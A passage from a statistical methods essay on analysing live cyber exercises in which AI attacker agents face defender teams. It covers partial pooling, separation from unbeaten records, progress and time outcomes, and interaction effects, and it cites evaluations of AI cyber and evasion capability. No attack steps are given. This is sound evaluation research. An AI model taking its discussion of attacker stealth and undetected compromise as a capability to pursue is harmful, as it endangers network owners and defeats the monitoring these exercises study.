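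Generalising from the teams an attacker has met to the wider population also adds uncertainty. If an attacker has played six even matches, each against a different team, the standard error of its logit relative to the average of those six teams is about 0.8. If the standard deviation between teams is 1 logit, the standard error relative to the population average is about 0.9, because the six teams may be stronger or weaker than usual. Comparisons between two agents that met the same six teams avoid this extra uncertainty.

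Fixed effects are the better choice if the six teams are the only ones of interest, for example because they are all the shifts of one security operations centre. Gelman makes a related distinction between the spread of the groups in the data and the spread of the population they come from. With as few as six teams, an organiser can estimate how much those teams differed more precisely than how much security teams differ in general.

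Random effects are only as representative as the teams they are estimated from. If all six teams volunteered because they were confident of winning, the estimates will apply to confident volunteers and may not hold for other teams.

#### Scenarios

Another reason to keep the scenarios fixed, besides the lack of information about their spread, is that the organisers graded the three networks before anyone played. A common distribution for their difficulties would ignore that grading and treat the networks as interchangeable before any results are seen.

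Random scenario effects would serve the organisers' sensible aim of predicting results on a fourth network, but with only three networks, the prediction would depend almost entirely on the prior. Fixed scenario effects avoid this by limiting the conclusions to the three networks that people defended. If the data are so thin that even the fixed effects are unstable, a wide normal prior on each difficulty will stabilise them without requiring an estimate of how much difficulty varies between networks.

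Gelman also suggests giving several poorly estimated spreads a common distribution and learning its scale from the data. In an agricultural-style experiment with nine spreads, this removed many unrealistically large values. A live exercise has only two or three spreads, which would give little information about a common scale.

### HiBayES and evaluations with little data

The UK AI Security Institute has published *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework for analysing AI evaluations with models of this kind. It combines partial pooling, Bayesian estimates and formal comparisons between models. Cost is one motivation. According to the institute's summary, also titled *HiBayES*, a single task can use hundreds of dollars' worth of computation, which leads evaluators to use smaller data sets.

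In the simplest example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The central part of the model is:

correct answers in a domain ~ Binomial(number of questions, p)

logit(p) = domain effect

domain effect ~ Normal(overall mean, τ)

τ ~ half-normal(0.1)

The symbol ~ means "has the distribution". The model estimated success rates of 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning, close to the raw rates.

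#### What "low data" means

Luettgau and colleagues write that the framework gives stable estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. Their low-data example uses GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents. They tested four models, two of them at several levels of reasoning effort, with ten attempts per task.

Ten attempts is a small number for one task, but the GAIA data set had 11,650 observations in total and at least 789 for each model. Its 165 tasks also give a lot of information about how much tasks vary. Partial pooling suits data like this, with many groups and a little data on each. A live exercise has only four agents and six teams, with little data on each, so the GAIA example does not show that the method would work there.

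Stability is also a weaker property than accuracy. A model that gave every attacker a 50% chance would be perfectly stable.

The agents in the GAIA test tended to pass all ten attempts at a task or fail all ten. Luettgau and colleagues found that a beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary more from task to task, fitted these results better than an ordinary binomial model, and they recommend it for agent evaluations. The choice between the two models makes no difference when each combination of agent, team and scenario occurs only once, because one win or loss can't show whether repeated attempts would tend to have the same result.

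#### The comparison with error bars

Luettgau and colleagues contrast their approach with that of Miller (2024), who they say recommends adding error bars to evaluation scores and comparing models with t-tests. They consider this a good start but object that the usual formulas need about 20 to 30 data points per group.

The objection holds for a small exercise. Agent B won 67% of its six matches, and the usual error bar of plus or minus 38 percentage points extends to an impossible 104%. The Wilson interval avoids this problem without a Bayesian model. It also uses only the six results, and it runs from 30% to 90%. Its main limitation is that it does not adjust for B's opponents and scenarios.

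The comparison is less convincing for large data sets. When Luettgau and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks, their model and ordinary t-tests gave similar differences. In the example with two domains, they criticise a paired t-test because it would require equal numbers of coding and reasoning questions. But those questions had no natural pairs, and an unpaired test can handle unequal numbers.

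#### Testing the published prior

The half-normal prior with scale 0.1 would shrink estimates much more in a live exercise than in the coding example. If the spread were exactly 0.1, the shrinkage formula would give the 1,257 coding questions about 76% of the weight in their own domain's estimate. An attacker's six even matches would get only about 1.5% of the weight in that attacker's estimate.

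However, the framework estimates the spread rather than fixing it at 0.1, so these weights illustrate sensitivity to the prior and do not refute the framework. In the coding example, the two domains differ by about 1.8 logits, a difference established by thousands of answers. By a rough calculation, the estimated spread rises to about 0.35, and the coding questions keep about 97% of the weight. This is consistent with the small shrinkage that Luettgau and colleagues report.

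The data from a small exercise can't outweigh the prior in the same way. Suppose four attackers play six even matches each, and their raw results vary as much as expected for a true spread of 1. With the same prior, the estimated spread would barely move, and each attacker's own record would still get less than 2% of the weight.

Luettgau and colleagues do not recommend 0.1 for every problem. They used a scale of 0.5 for the spread between models in the GAIA example and advise analysts to run prior predictive checks, simulating results from the prior to see whether they look reasonable. Such a check would show that a spread of 0.1 gives 95% of attackers a 45% to 55% chance of success in an otherwise even match, which few organisers would believe about a mixed group of AI agents.

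The prior can also affect how the analyst reads the intervals. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that two models perform equivalently if the narrower of their 95% intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. By this rule, an attacker with one win in one match (20% to 90% in the earlier table) would be equivalent to one with four wins in six (30% to 84%). To claim equivalence, the analyst needs an interval for the difference between the two attackers that excludes any difference large enough to matter, and needs to check that a wider prior gives the same answer.

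## What can be learned when one side wins every match?

Agent A won all six of its matches in the invented exercise, so its record puts no upper limit on its ability. Suppose A's opposition was average overall and an average attacker would have had an even chance in each match. The probability of six straight wins is then 15% for an attacker with an ability of 1, 47% for an ability of 2, 90% for 4 and 99.8% for 8. A higher ability always makes the six wins more probable, so maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate of A's ability. Statisticians call this pattern separation.

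Albert and Anderson proved the general condition in 1984, and Kosmidis and Firth (2018) restate it in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*. For matches, some estimate is infinite if and only if there is a set of coefficients, not all zero, for which the logit is never negative when the attacker won and never positive when it lost. The separation is complete if the logit is also never exactly zero, and quasi-complete otherwise. A positive ability for A and zero for everything else meets the condition.

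Fischer (1981), in *On the Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum-Likelihood Estimates in the Rasch Model*, used a graph with arrows to state when an incomplete Rasch table has finite estimates. For attackers and teams, we can draw an arrow from the winner of each match to the loser. The estimates are finite only if we can follow the arrows from any participant to any other. The invented schedule is connected, but no arrow leads to A because nobody beat it. A connected schedule therefore doesn't rule out separation, which depends on the results.

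### How one perfect record spreads

In the invented exercise, A's infinite ability estimate leads to other infinite estimates. It predicts A's six wins with certainty, so those matches provide no information about the teams or networks. Team 1 won all its matches among the other 18, because its only defeat was against A. Its estimated strength therefore becomes infinite too, which removes three more matches. In the remaining 15, attackers won all five matches on the easy network and lost all five on the hard one. Removing those ten leaves five matches on the medium network, where B and C won all of theirs and D lost both of its matches.

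The separation is therefore complete. For example, A could have an ability of 10, B and C an ability of 1, and D an ability of −1. Team 1 could have a strength of 6 and the other teams 0, and the networks could have difficulties of −3, 0 and 3. With μ at 0, the logit is then positive in all 14 matches that the attackers won and negative in all 10 that they lost. Doubling every number makes all 24 results more probable, and so does each further doubling.

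The fit looks perfect, but we can't use it to compare agents. The model fits equally well if we raise C's ability to 2 or raise B's instead, so we can't rank B against C by maximum likelihood, although neither has a perfect record.

Software may not warn the analyst that an estimate is infinite. Kosmidis and Firth analysed 262 basketball games from the 2014–15 NBA season with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the logit of one team's probability of beating another is the difference between their strengths. The Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games. R's standard function put them 19.24 logits below the San Antonio Spurs, with a standard error of 844.97, and gave no warning that both values were actually infinite. Taken at face value, these numbers provide no evidence that the 76ers were worse than the Spurs, who had won 13 of their 17 games.

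*Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (Rusch, Sablica and Hornik, 2026) compares how statistical packages handle this. SAS and SPSS check for fitted probabilities close to 0 or 1 during fitting, which is not a fully reliable sign. Stata by default removes the terms responsible and their associated observations. Rusch and colleagues recommend checking for the problem directly in every analysis of categorical data, and their R package divoRce identifies the observations and coefficients involved.

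### Dropping, penalising or pooling

The oldest remedy is to drop the perfect record, and Stata does a version of this by default. *Rasch Analysis of the Mathematics Self Concept Questionnaire* (2018) describes removing people and questions with perfect or zero scores as the usual practice in Rasch analysis. In a security exercise, this would remove the attacker that the organisers most need to know about. *Verifying the existence of maximum likelihood estimates for generalized linear models* (2019) explains that the coefficients with finite estimates are still usable when separation is quasi-complete, but that complete separation leaves nothing meaningful to estimate. The invented exercise is an example of complete separation, since dropping A leads to dropping everything else.

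A worse option is to keep A's matches and delete the term for A's ability. A's six wins would then lower the teams' estimated abilities. *Bias Reduction as a Remedy to the Consequences of Infinite Estimates* (2021) reports that most methods in econometrics omit the terms responsible for infinite estimates, and warns that doing so can be problematic.

David Firth's penalty keeps all the data. It adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix to the log-likelihood. For one attacker against opposition of known, average strength, this is the same as adding half a win and half a loss to the record:

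p = (wins + ½)/(matches + 1)

A's estimated chance of winning is 6.5/7, or 93%. Kosmidis and Firth proved that the penalty gives finite estimates in any logistic model whose coefficients the design can identify. The penalty also pulls the predictions toward an even chance in every match.

The penalty needs no assumption about how much attackers vary, so it is a useful check on a model with fixed effects. But it shrinks estimates very little, and a single win still gives an estimate of 75%. The estimates also have a ceiling, because six matches can produce only seven different records. The usual 95% interval around A's estimate ends at 5.7 logits, so an attacker with an ability of 6 would always fall outside it.

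Rusch and colleagues mention the view that such penalties don't really solve the problem of inference. They attribute it to Charles Geyer, a statistician who prefers to report what the results can rule out. In Geyer (2023), in *Stat 5421 Lecture Notes*, the confidence interval after a perfect record has only one informative end. For A, we find the lowest chance of winning at which six straight wins would still happen 5% of the time:

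p⁶ = 0.05, so p = 61%

The interval runs from 61% to 100%. It assumes the same chance of winning in every match, but it uses no prior and no arbitrary upper limit.

#### What pooling supplies

With partial pooling and a spread of τ, the earlier equation for an unbeaten attacker becomes

6(1 − p) = θ/τ²

The left side, which is the upward push from the six wins, shrinks as p approaches 1, so the two sides are equal at a finite ability that depends on τ.

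| Spread of abilities (τ) | A's most probable ability | Chance against average opposition | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 63% | 43% to 80% |
| 1 | 1.29 | 78% | 48% to 94% |
| 2 | 2.26 | 91% | 50% to 99% |

The lower end of the interval moves by 7 percentage points and the upper end by 19. The wins provide most of the evidence against low abilities, but only the assumed distribution makes very high ones unlikely. These results support the conclusion that A is probably better than average. An estimate that A would lose one match in five against average opposition comes from the choice of τ, because A never lost.

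### Why tougher opposition helps more than repeats

Suppose the organisers can run six more matches for A. They could repeat the same kind of match or make the opposition 2 logits tougher, with a harder network, a stronger team or both. Suppose also that A would win all six repeats, or three of the six tougher matches. Each cell in the table gives A's estimated chance of beating average opposition.

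| Spread (τ) | After the first 6 wins | After 6 more wins over average opposition | After 3 wins in 6 against tougher opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 71% | 70% |
| 1 | 78% | 85% | 83% |
| 2 | 91% | 94% | 89% |
| No prior | No finite estimate | No finite estimate | 91% |

Twelve straight wins still leave the upper limit to the prior. Three losses supply one from the data, even with no prior at all.

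The organisers need to know that the tougher matches are 2 logits tougher, and they can learn this only from other attackers with mixed results on the same networks. In the invented exercise, B, C and D lost all six of their matches on the hard network. Their losses show that the network is hard for them but put no upper limit on its difficulty, so it is unclear how much A's two wins there show about A's ability. Adding a network between medium and hard would help more than adding an even harder one.

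Choosing opponents in response to results can bias an analysis, but the organisers can set a rule beforehand, such as moving any agent that wins its first three matches to a harder network. The model can account for such a rule because the data include the results that trigger it.

The same problem affects tests without defenders. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* warns that ranges without defences will soon be so easy that they can't distinguish between the most capable models. A CWE-bench task that every agent always solved, or that no agent ever solved, would give no information about which agent was better.

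### What partial progress adds

An attacker can lose because the defenders stopped it at once or because time ran out just before it reached the objective. Recording how far the attacker got distinguishes these cases. This would help most with Agent D, which lost five of its six matches. It would not help with Agent A if winning is the top grade, because A would get that grade in every match and its estimate would still be infinite. *Mean and median bias reduction* (2021) covers separation in models with several ordered grades and applies penalties like Firth's to those models.

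For a finer score to help, progress also has to vary. In Balassone and colleagues' contests, only one of the 46 teams gained full control of its opponent's machine. Most attack scores were close to zero, so a finer attack score would have added little information about the attackers.

#### Flags

If a network holds K flags, the simplest model treats the number captured as binomial:

flags captured ~ Binomial(K, p)

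logit(p) = μ + α − δ − β

This assumes that each flag is a separate trial. With 30 flags at even odds, one match would be as informative as 30 wins or losses.

Real flags tend to be captured or missed in groups. On the undefended 30-machine network in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the attacker captured 20 flags in two groups of ten. The last ten all required a single step that it never found. The result is closer to three independent trials than to 30, and treating it as 30 would make the standard error about three times too small.

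A match-level random effect allows for this:

logit(p) = μ + α − δ − β + u, where u ~ Normal(0, σ²)

Every flag in a match shares the same u. If the attacker gets past one obstacle that protects many machines, u is high and the attacker captures many flags. The spread σ measures how much matches differ for reasons the other terms don't explain. The table gives rough planning figures for one match at even odds. It treats a win or loss as a single flag and gives variances in squared logits.

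| Match spread (σ) | Variance from one win or loss | Variance from 30 flags | Wins or losses that 30 flags are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0.13 | 30 |
| 1 | 5.9 | 1.2 | 5 |
| 2 | 10.9 | 4.6 | 2.4 |

When matches vary a lot, hundreds of flags on one network are no substitute for a few more matches. The match effect doesn't remove separation either. In the *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* cells where the attacker captured no flags, the estimated rate is still zero unless the model includes a prior or penalty.

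When each pairing plays only once, the match effect also includes any interaction between the two sides. Suppose B is unusually bad at attacking Team 1. This interaction lowers u in their match, as does bad luck, and the model can estimate only the two combined, with a variance equal to the sum of their variances. Separating them requires repeated matches for at least some pairings, because the interaction recurs each time the same two sides play, while luck varies from match to match.

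#### Stages

Some objectives have a natural order. A match could score 0 if the attacker gains no access, 1 for a first foothold, 2 for control of several machines and 3 for the final objective. David Andrich's rating scale model of 1978 applies the Rasch equation to each pair of neighbouring stages:

log[P(stage k)/P(stage k − 1)] = μ + α − δ − β − κₖ

The thresholds κ₁, κ₂ and κ₃ are the same on every network. Suppose they are −1, 0 and 1. In an average match, the probabilities of finishing at stages 0 to 3 are 13%, 37%, 37% and 13%. If the attacker is 1 logit better, the probabilities become 2%, 15%, 41% and 41%.

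Geoff Masters's partial credit model of 1982 gives each network its own thresholds, since a foothold may be easy to gain on one network and the hardest part of another. This is more realistic but requires more coefficients. For the invented exercise, which has only 24 matches, the win-or-loss model has 11 free coefficients. With four possible scores, the rating scale model has 13 and the partial credit model has 17. The rating scale model is the safer choice for an exercise of this size, provided that the stages mean much the same thing on each network.

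The estimated thresholds can be in the wrong order if attackers rarely finish at one of the stages, perhaps because anyone who gains a foothold then takes several machines. Andrich treats this as a sign that the scores do not represent increasing levels of success. The organisers could then merge that stage with a neighbouring one, preferably after trial runs and before the exercise.

Counting stages can add information to wins and losses, but it can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 on a 32-step network, with ten attempts each. Mythos Preview finished three times and averaged 22 steps, while Opus 4.6 never finished and averaged 16. The difference in wins alone is weak evidence (p = 0.21 on Fisher's exact test). Treating the steps as 320 independent trials for each model would make the gap almost five standard errors, but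 the steps are not independent.

But the three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps Mythos Preview completed. Its other seven runs averaged about 18, not far above Opus's 16. Most of the gap in average progress therefore comes from the same three wins.

#### Time

Time can distinguish between attackers that always win. A survival model describes the rate at which an attacker reaches the objective, given that it hasn't done so yet:

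log(rate) = μ + α − δ − β

In this version the rate stays constant during a match, and an extra unit of ability multiplies it by 2.7. These units are logarithms of rates, so they cannot be compared with the logits above.

Suppose also that A's six wins took 420 minutes in total. The estimated rate is then one win per 70 minutes, with a rough 95% interval from one per 31 minutes to one per 156. This estimate is finite even without a prior. The problem now occurs at the other end of the scale, because a team that never loses has an estimated rate of zero.

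If time runs out before the attacker wins, the time to a win is censored, meaning the analyst knows only that it was longer than the limit. A censored match contributes to the likelihood the probability of lasting that long without a win, so it counts less against the attacker if the limit was short. This method works if the limit was fixed in advance, but not if the organisers stop matches early because the attacker seems stuck, since the stopping time then depends on how the attack was going.

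*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* reports the time to the first flag in 60-minute sessions. The table shows the cases in which the attacker captured at least one flag.

| Network | Machine defended | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | None | 29 minutes (no defender) | 29 minutes (no defender) |
| 6 machines | One key machine | 53 minutes | 38 minutes |
| 30 machines | None | 22 minutes (no defender) | 22 minutes (no defender) |
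| 30 machines | One web server | 34 minutes | 47 minutes |
| 30 machines | One database machine | 26 minutes | 51 minutes |
| 30 machines | One employee's machine | 23 minutes | 32 minutes |

The number of captured flags was almost identical for the two defenders. The attacker took longer against alias2-mini on the larger network, but this may reflect ordinary variation between runs rather than better defense. In the row for the database machine, the first flag also took longer, 51 minutes instead of 22, even though a defender there had little opportunity to delay the attacker, which never reached that part of the network.

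### FrontierCS 2 and shared run effects

*FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines several measures of progress in one model. The benchmark, released in October 2026, has 48 tasks in computer science research. For nearly all of them, the researchers took the code behind a published paper and deleted the paper's main contribution. An AI agent has five hours to write a replacement, and it passes only if the replacement beats the original on every metric and every held-out workload. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 58% of its runs. No run passed on 16 of the tasks, so pass or fail alone could not distinguish the agents on a third of the benchmark.

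The model therefore uses two kinds of result from each run. It records which metrics the agent beat, and it records the margin between the agent's overall score and that of the original code. For a metric with difficulty β, the chance of success is

logit P(beats the metric) = θ + u − β

where θ is the agent's strength and u is the run effect. The margin follows a normal distribution whose average also rises with θ + u. Because both measures share u, the model does not count one lucky run as several independent successes.

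Mang and colleagues also deal with three problems that live matches would share:

- If every run beat or missed two metrics together, the model merges them. Flags that always fall together could have the same treatment.
- If a run failed but outscored the original, the model uses only the fact that its margin was at least zero. Most runs that outscored the original did in fact fail on some metric or workload.
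- If nobody beat a metric, a prior draws its difficulty toward the other evidence about the task. The estimate stays finite.

The fitted run effect has a standard deviation of 2.04 logits. An agent with an even chance on a typical run could have anything from a 2% to a 98% chance on a particular run. But each of the 13 agents in the fit tried each task only once, so the 2.04 includes both luck and how well a particular agent suits a particular task.

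The margin is a noisy measure of an agent's strength. Based on the fitted values, an estimate from one margin has a variance of about 19 squared logits, compared with about 11 for an estimate from one pass-or-fail result at even odds. The margin is most useful on tasks that are far too hard or too easy, where a pass-or-fail result provides almost no information.

The shared effect can carry over directly to live matches, with flags, stages and times in place of metrics and margins, but the precision of the estimates can't. The fit used 624 runs, enough to estimate five general quantities such as the spread of the run effect, and its intervals came from resampling the 48 tasks. Three networks are too few to resample, and a model fitted to 24 matches would need a prior on σ. The original code in FrontierCS 2 also never reacts to the agent, while a live team may respond to losing its first flag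 by protecting the rest. A shared match effect describes that kind of response only roughly, and a model of live matches also needs a term for the team.

### Progress that defenders would punish

A measure of progress can reward an attacker that tries everything at once. Such an attacker may collect many flags on an undefended network, but a real security team would notice it and shut it out. AISI acknowledges that its ranges do not penalise actions that would trigger alerts. Progress and stealth can also develop separately. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that overall cyber capability rose sharply while evasion barely changed, at 52% for GPT-6 Astra and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

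Using live defenders partly addresses this objection, because a noisy attacker gives them more chances to stop it. Organisers can address it further by including detection in the outcome. *Synthetic APTs* (2026), which sets AI attackers against an AI defender, records the time from the attacker's first observable action to the first detection. It also classifies each experiment as "compromise" if the attacker gains domain-level control or spreads to at least three machines, and as "defended" if the attacker gets no further than one machine. An attacker that spreads to exactly two machines without domain-level control fits neither category, which is a good reason to use an ordered scale with a middle grade.

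Detection speed is a poor substitute for who wins, though. On the simulated company network in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did but lost more machines. In CISA's exercise, by contrast, response times distinguished two organisations that had both lost.

A combined scale could give the attacker 0 for failing, 1 for reaching the objective after the defenders detect it, and 2 for reaching it undetected. If the defenders had detected A in some of its six wins, A would not have the top score in every match, and its results could put an upper limit on its ability. Ability would then mean skill at winning undetected, which would depend partly on how good the teams' monitoring tools were.

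## Can the model show that one attacker is unusually strong against one defender?

The additive equation gives each attacker a single ability, which applies against every team. In practice, one team's monitoring tools might catch an agent's methods at once while another team's tools miss them. An analyst can allow for this by adding an interaction, γ, for each pairing:

logit P(attacker wins) = μ + α − δ − β + γ

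A positive γ means the attacker does better against this team than its ability and the team's strength predict. With only one or two matches per pairing, the results can't show that any particular γ differs from zero, and they contain almost no information about how large such effects usually are.

One pairing is never enough to reveal an interaction, because a win could also come from a strong agent or a weak team. The smallest useful comparison has two agents and two teams on the same network. If the model is additive, the four logits satisfy

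(B against Team 1) − (B against Team 4) − (C against Team 1) + (C against Team 4) = 0

Attacker abilities and defender strengths cancel in this combination of four pairings, so anything left over is interaction. If each pairing plays one even match, with the planning variance of 4, the combination has a standard error of √16, or 4 logits. If γ has a spread of 0.5, its true value is typically about 1 logit. Reducing the standard error to 1 logit would take 16 matches per pairing, or 64 in all.

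Researchers can reach such numbers with simulated defenders. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) uses 1,000 episodes for each tested combination. By the end of training, the fuller of its two attacker versions was 14.5% more successful than the simpler one against one defender, but about equally successful against another. This looks like an interaction, although a difference in percentages can disappear on the logit scale.

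*The MAL Simulator* (2026) reports a result closer to additivity. An unfamiliar attacker lowered every defender's score, but the best defender stayed the best. However, a ranking can stay stable even when attacker and defender effects are not additive. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, show that Elo, the chess rating system, can fail even in simple games with a consistent ranking, because it assumes that strengths are additive.

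### Why a single match can't reveal the spread of γ

Suppose the attacker has a 30% chance of winning in half of all pairings and a 70% chance in the other half, and nobody knows which pairings are which. If each pairing plays once, attackers win about half the matches, just as they would if every pairing were even.

The variance doesn't help either. If the chance of winning, p, varies between pairings and has an average of m, the variance of a single result is

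average of p(1 − p) + variance of p = m(1 − m)

The first term is luck within pairings, and the second is the difference between pairings. When one rises, the other falls by the same amount. Bolker (2011), in *reference on unidentifiability of observation-level variance in Bernoulli variables*, quotes Peter Dalgaard making this point and asks whether anyone knows of a printed proof. Skrondal and Rabe-Hesketh (2007), in *Redundant Overdispersion Parameters in Multilevel Models for Categorical Responses*, call this result well known but note that analysts often include a parameter for the extra variance anyway.

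Fitting an ordinary logit model can nevertheless appear to reveal a spread in γ. Random interactions pull average win rates toward 50%, so an attacker with a 2-logit advantage wins 88% of its matches if γ is always zero and 87% on average if γ has a spread of 0.5. *Marginally Interpretable Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (Gory, Craigmile and MacEachern, 2016) describes a 2011 proof by Kim and Kim that this small effect is enough to estimate the spread with unlimited data, a result it calls the Kim Paradox. The paradox disappears if the model's coefficients describe average win rates, because single results then contain no information about the spread.

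Their version of the paradox also treats the other coefficients as known. In a live exercise they are unknown, and slightly smaller differences in ability would explain the 87% just as well.

A continuous outcome does not solve the problem by itself. *Misspecifying the Shape of a Random Effects Distribution* (2012) notes that with one observation per group, a normal model completely confounds the group's effect with the error. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, develop tests for continuous results between players, such as winning margins. When every pair plays m times, their measure of misfit converges to

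true misfit + noise variance/m

Their separate estimate of the noise compares results within a pair, so it needs m to be at least 2.

### What one or two wins are worth

The analyst can still choose a spread for γ and calculate what a result implies. Suppose a pairing would be even without any interaction. The earlier equation for an unbeaten attacker then applies, with γ in place of ability:

wins × (1 − p) = γ/(spread of γ)²

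For a spread of 0.5, one win gives γ = 0.12 and two wins give γ = 0.22.

| Record of the pairing | Attacker's chance if γ has a spread of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| No matches | 50% |
| 1 win | 53% |
| 2 wins | 56% |
| 6 wins | 63% |
| 20 wins | 76% |

(With a spread of 1, the chances match those of the unbeaten attackers in the earlier table.)

Results that the additive model already predicts have even less effect. Under that model, B had a 10% chance of beating Team 1 on the hard network. If γ has a spread of 0.5 and the other effects stay fixed, B's loss there lowers that estimated chance only to 9.8%.

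Two matches per pairing give very little information about the spread of the interaction. In an otherwise even pairing, both matches go the same way 50% of the time if there is no interaction, 53% if the spread is 0.5 and 59% if it is 1. Among 24 such pairings, the expected numbers with matching results are 12.0, 12.7 and 14.1, but the count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.4.

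To have an 80% chance of detecting a spread of 0.5 with a one-sided test at the 5% level, an organiser would need about 2,000 pairings with two matches each. Using fewer pairings and repeating each one more often would take fewer matches in total, since about 20 matches in each of 24 pairings would also be enough. Both figures are optimistic because they assume the analyst already knows every ability, strength and difficulty.

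Including γ with an assumed spread can still be sensible when predicting a match. With a spread of 0.5, the attacker would have between a 27% and a 73% chance of winning in 95% of otherwise even pairings. An additive model treats all these pairings as even, so its predictions for particular pairings are too confident if interactions exist.

### Interactions that the schedule hides

Another problem is that the invented schedule gives the same assignments to Teams 1 and 4, to Teams 2 and 5, and to Teams 3 and 6. Each agent therefore meets both teams in a pair on the same network.

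B lost to Teams 1 and 4 and won its other four matches. Those two losses were also B's only matches on the hard network. There are three possible explanations besides bad luck or the general strength of those teams:

- The network is hard for everyone.
- B is unusually bad on that network.
- B is unusually bad against Teams 1 and 4.

Other agents' results help assess the first explanation, because C and D also lost all four of their matches on the hard network. The second and third are completely confounded, and repeating the same schedule would never separate them.

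Four agents and six teams give 3 × 5 = 15 independent interaction contrasts. Six of these involve differences between the pairs of teams, and the schedule confounds those six with the networks. The additive model uses two of the six to estimate network difficulty, so its difficulty estimates include any real interaction in those two contrasts.

The other nine contrasts compare teams within a pair, where the network is the same, and show no sign of an interaction. In 10 of the 12 comparisons, the agent had the same result against both teams. The exceptions are C and D, which both lost to Team 1 and beat Team 4, as we would expect if Team 1 is stronger overall.

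A second round could move each pairing from the easy network to the medium one, from medium to hard, or from hard to easy. B would then meet Teams 1 and 4 on the easy network and Teams 2 and 5 on the hard one. In principle, this would separate the second explanation from the third, but the estimates would still be imprecise after 24 more matches.

### Tukey's test

John Tukey proposed a way to test for some interactions in 1949, for tables with one continuous result in each cell. Franck and Osborne (2016), in *Exploring Interaction Effects in Two-Factor Studies using the hiddenf Package in R*, explain the difficulty. A separate interaction for every cell fits the table perfectly and leaves nothing from which to estimate the error. Tukey allowed only one pattern of interaction, which in the notation for matches is

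result = μ + α − δ + ν × α × δ + error

The single new coefficient, ν, uses one degree of freedom. If ν is positive, attackers' expected results differ more against stronger teams. Suppose two attackers have abilities of 1 and −1, and ν is 0.5. Their expected results differ by 3 against a team with a strength of 1, but by only 1 against a team with a strength of −1.

To run the test, the analyst fits the additive model, squares its fitted values, and adds the squares as another predictor. An F test then shows whether the new term explains more variation than chance would. A table of four agents and six teams leaves 14 degrees of freedom for the error, or 12 if the model also estimates the difficulties of three networks.

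Tukey's test can detect only the pattern of interaction it was designed for. Franck and Osborne apply several tests to the proportion of bacteria samples that belonged to one strain at each of four turkey-processing plants over five years. Tukey's test does not detect an interaction (p = 0.71). A test that allows two groups of plants to change differently over time does detect one (p = 0.03, after correcting for the seven possible groupings). In a live exercise, Tukey's test could likewise miss an agent that beats one particular team for some special reason.

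It would also need a different kind of outcome. The logarithm of the time to the objective might work if every attacker reached it, but the times of unsuccessful attackers are censored. For wins and losses, an analyst could add the square of the fitted logit to a logistic model. In the invented exercise, the unpenalised logits are infinite, so this version would need a penalty or prior, and it would have little power with 24 binary results.

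A significant result can also come from the choice of scale. R-universe's *Analysis of Two-Way Tables* (2024) describes software that looks for a transformation of the outcome to remove this kind of interaction. The logit is already such a transformation for probabilities, as the earlier hand calculation for B against Teams 1 and 4 showed.

### When the participants change

The additive model also assumes that abilities and strengths stay the same throughout the exercise, but defenders may learn an agent's habits, teams get tired, and a developer may update an agent between matches.

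The simplest correction for learning counts the team's earlier matches, e:

logit P(attacker wins) = μ + α − δ − β − λe

Here λ is the strength that a team gains from each match. Suppose every team meets A first, then B, C and D. If λ is 0.3 logits, D faces teams that are 0.9 logits stronger than they were against A. D would then appear 0.9 logits weaker than A even if the two agents were equally good. Adding λ to the model would not correct this, because the order of play is completely confounded with the opponent.

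Organisers can avoid this by rotating the order so that each agent comes first, second, third and fourth about equally often. The split can be exact with four or eight teams, but not with six. With perfect rotation, 24 matches with even odds would still give λ a standard error of about 0.37, so a gain of 0.3 per match could easily go undetected.

Randomizing the order protects against this confounding only on average. Nyberg and colleagues chose the attacker's strategy at random before each of their 134 episodes, but none of the five human defenders faced both strategies.

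The effect of experience may also depend on the opponent. In *Towards Type Agnostic Cyber Defense Agents* (2024), simulated defenders that trained against several types of attacker did better on average than those that trained against one. An analyst could therefore count a team's earlier matches against the same agent separately from its other matches. In the invented exercise, that count is always zero because no pairing meets twice. A second meeting would make it possible to estimate this effect, but a changed result could come from learning or luck. Learning therefore interferes with the repeat matches that an analyst needs to estimate γ.

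*Bounded Reasoning* (2026) is better designed for studying learning. People defended a six-node model of a cloud network against an automated attacker for 40 rounds. These rounds are much simpler than a live match, but a researcher can follow how each person changes.

Fatigue can cancel out learning. Dykstra and Paul collected 361 surveys from 126 operators at the US National Security Agency for *Cyber Operations Stress Survey (COSS)*. Over operations that averaged 5.1 hours, reported fatigue rose by 16% and frustration by 12%. In *Understanding Cognitive Stress in Tactical Cyber Operations*, Paul and Dykstra add that both begin to compound after five hours, although operators kept up their performance. Feeling tired is therefore weak evidence that someone is defending badly, but the median successful run on AISI's hardest range lasted about three times as long as these operations.

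If a team gains 0.3 logits from experience in each match and loses 0.3 to fatigue, λ will be close to zero. An analyst can separate the two effects only if the time since the team's last rest varies independently of the number of matches it has played.

Agent updates are easier to control, since organisers can freeze the software for the whole exercise. If they can't, the model needs a separate ability estimate for the new version. When every agent changes on the same day, later results reflect both the update and what the teams have learned by then, so the schedule should include some matches with the old versions after that date.

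### Covariates, slopes and extra dimensions

A separate γ for each pairing is the most flexible kind of interaction, and other models restrict it. The table shows how many free coefficients each would add for four agents and six teams. In the invented exercise, there are 13 more results than free coefficients in the additive model.

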